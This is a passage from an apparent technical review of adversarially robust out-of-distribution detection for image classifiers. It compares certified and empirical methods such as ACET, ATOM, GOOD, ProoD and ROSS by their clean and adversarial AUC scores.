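| Clean AUC | 96.6% | 95.3% | 99.3% |
| AAUC | 88.0% | 87.6% | 4.6% |

The later paper's attack left the published network at 87.6%, so a stronger attack does not explain the drop. That value may be too high, given how the attack performed on GOOD80, but the attack clearly did not defeat the published network the way it defeated the retrained one.

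The remaining differences are the network, the outliers, the training radius and other training details. No experiment in either paper varies them one at a time. Training at three times the test radius could well give the published network a margin of safety. But the network of Bitterwolf and colleagues had no such margin and still reached 88.0%, so a larger radius cannot be the whole explanation.

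The retrained ACET network had an AAUC of only 5.6% on held-out images from OpenImages, the source of its training outliers, so unfamiliar test images are not the cause either. Yet it reached 91.3% on resized LSUN images, which contain obvious artefacts, and 99.9% on uniform noise. The network may have learned to resist attacks on outliers that are easy to recognise, and only to evade the training attack on the others.

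Meinke and colleagues say that training ACET and ATOM gives inconsistent results and sometimes produces almost no robustness. The published ACET networks support this. The one trained on CIFAR-100 had an AAUC of 0.0% against SVHN, while the CIFAR-10 network, which the same developers trained with the same method, reached 87.6%.

Meinke and colleagues also write that their retraining did not cause the low scores, because the published networks do even worse. Their measurements support this for ATOM on CIFAR-10 against SVHN (8.6% for the published network and 24.1% for the retrained one) but contradict it for ACET. The retrained ACET network's 4.6% is a fair result for one training run, but it does not prove that attacks defeat ACET in general, nor does the published network's 88.0% prove that a newly trained ACET network will be robust.

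Certified training can also fail, as GOOD did on CIFAR-100, but the failure is visible as a high bound or low classification accuracy. By contrast, a failed ACET network can appear excellent until someone finds the right attack.

### Higher scores without proof

Several uncertified detectors have AAUCs well above any certified value on the CIFAR-10 pairs. They include the two successful ACET networks and the published classifier that Meinke and colleagues combined with ProoD's discriminator. That classifier's training protects its predictions on in-distribution images and has no term for outliers, yet without the discriminator it had an AAUC of 84.0% against SVHN and 75.3% against CIFAR-100. Among the complete classifiers tested, GOOD100 has the best guarantees for those pairs, at 56.9% and 54.5%. ProoD's discriminator alone guarantees 65.6% and 57.1% with OpenImages as the outliers.

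The published classifier instead does worse on unaltered images, where its AUC against CIFAR-100 was 82.7%, compared with 90.0% for an ordinary ResNet-18. It is also less accurate. The attack lowered its AUC by only 7.4 points. A smooth classifier apparently resists changes to outliers as well as to genuine images, but nobody has proved how far this resistance extends for this network.

DISTRO had an average AAUC of 83.2% on eight test sets, and the published ACET network had 93.0% on the same sets. Both averages include noise. A 30-point gap between such scores and the guarantees could reflect real robustness, loose certificates or weak attacks.

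Stoica and colleagues report that ROSS, a recent empirical defence that scores an image from its noisy copies, improves on earlier methods by up to 40 AUC points under attack. Its average of 52.7% for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 8/255 is slightly above ProoD's certified 46.9% against SVHN, but the test sets differ and the attack used to evaluate ROSS did not target ROSS itself.

Stoica and colleagues argue that ROSS is inherently resistant to attack because it uses no gradients when it scores an image. This is weak evidence, because an attacker can still estimate how the score changes by querying the detector or by averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image.

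The effect of an attack on two older detectors, ODIN and PRO, depends on whether the attacker raises or lowers confidence. Both detectors alter every image slightly before scoring it, ODIN to raise confidence and PRO to lower it. PRO can therefore undo some of the confidence that an attacker has added to a chimpanzee photograph, but it further lowers confidence in a genuine dog photograph if an attacker has already reduced it. ODIN can restore some of the lost confidence in the dog photograph, but it adds to the false confidence in the chimpanzee photograph.

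ROSS is meant to withstand both attacks. The GAUC and AAUC of the certified methods measure robustness only to the first, so an attacker might still be able to get genuine photographs rejected even when these values are high.
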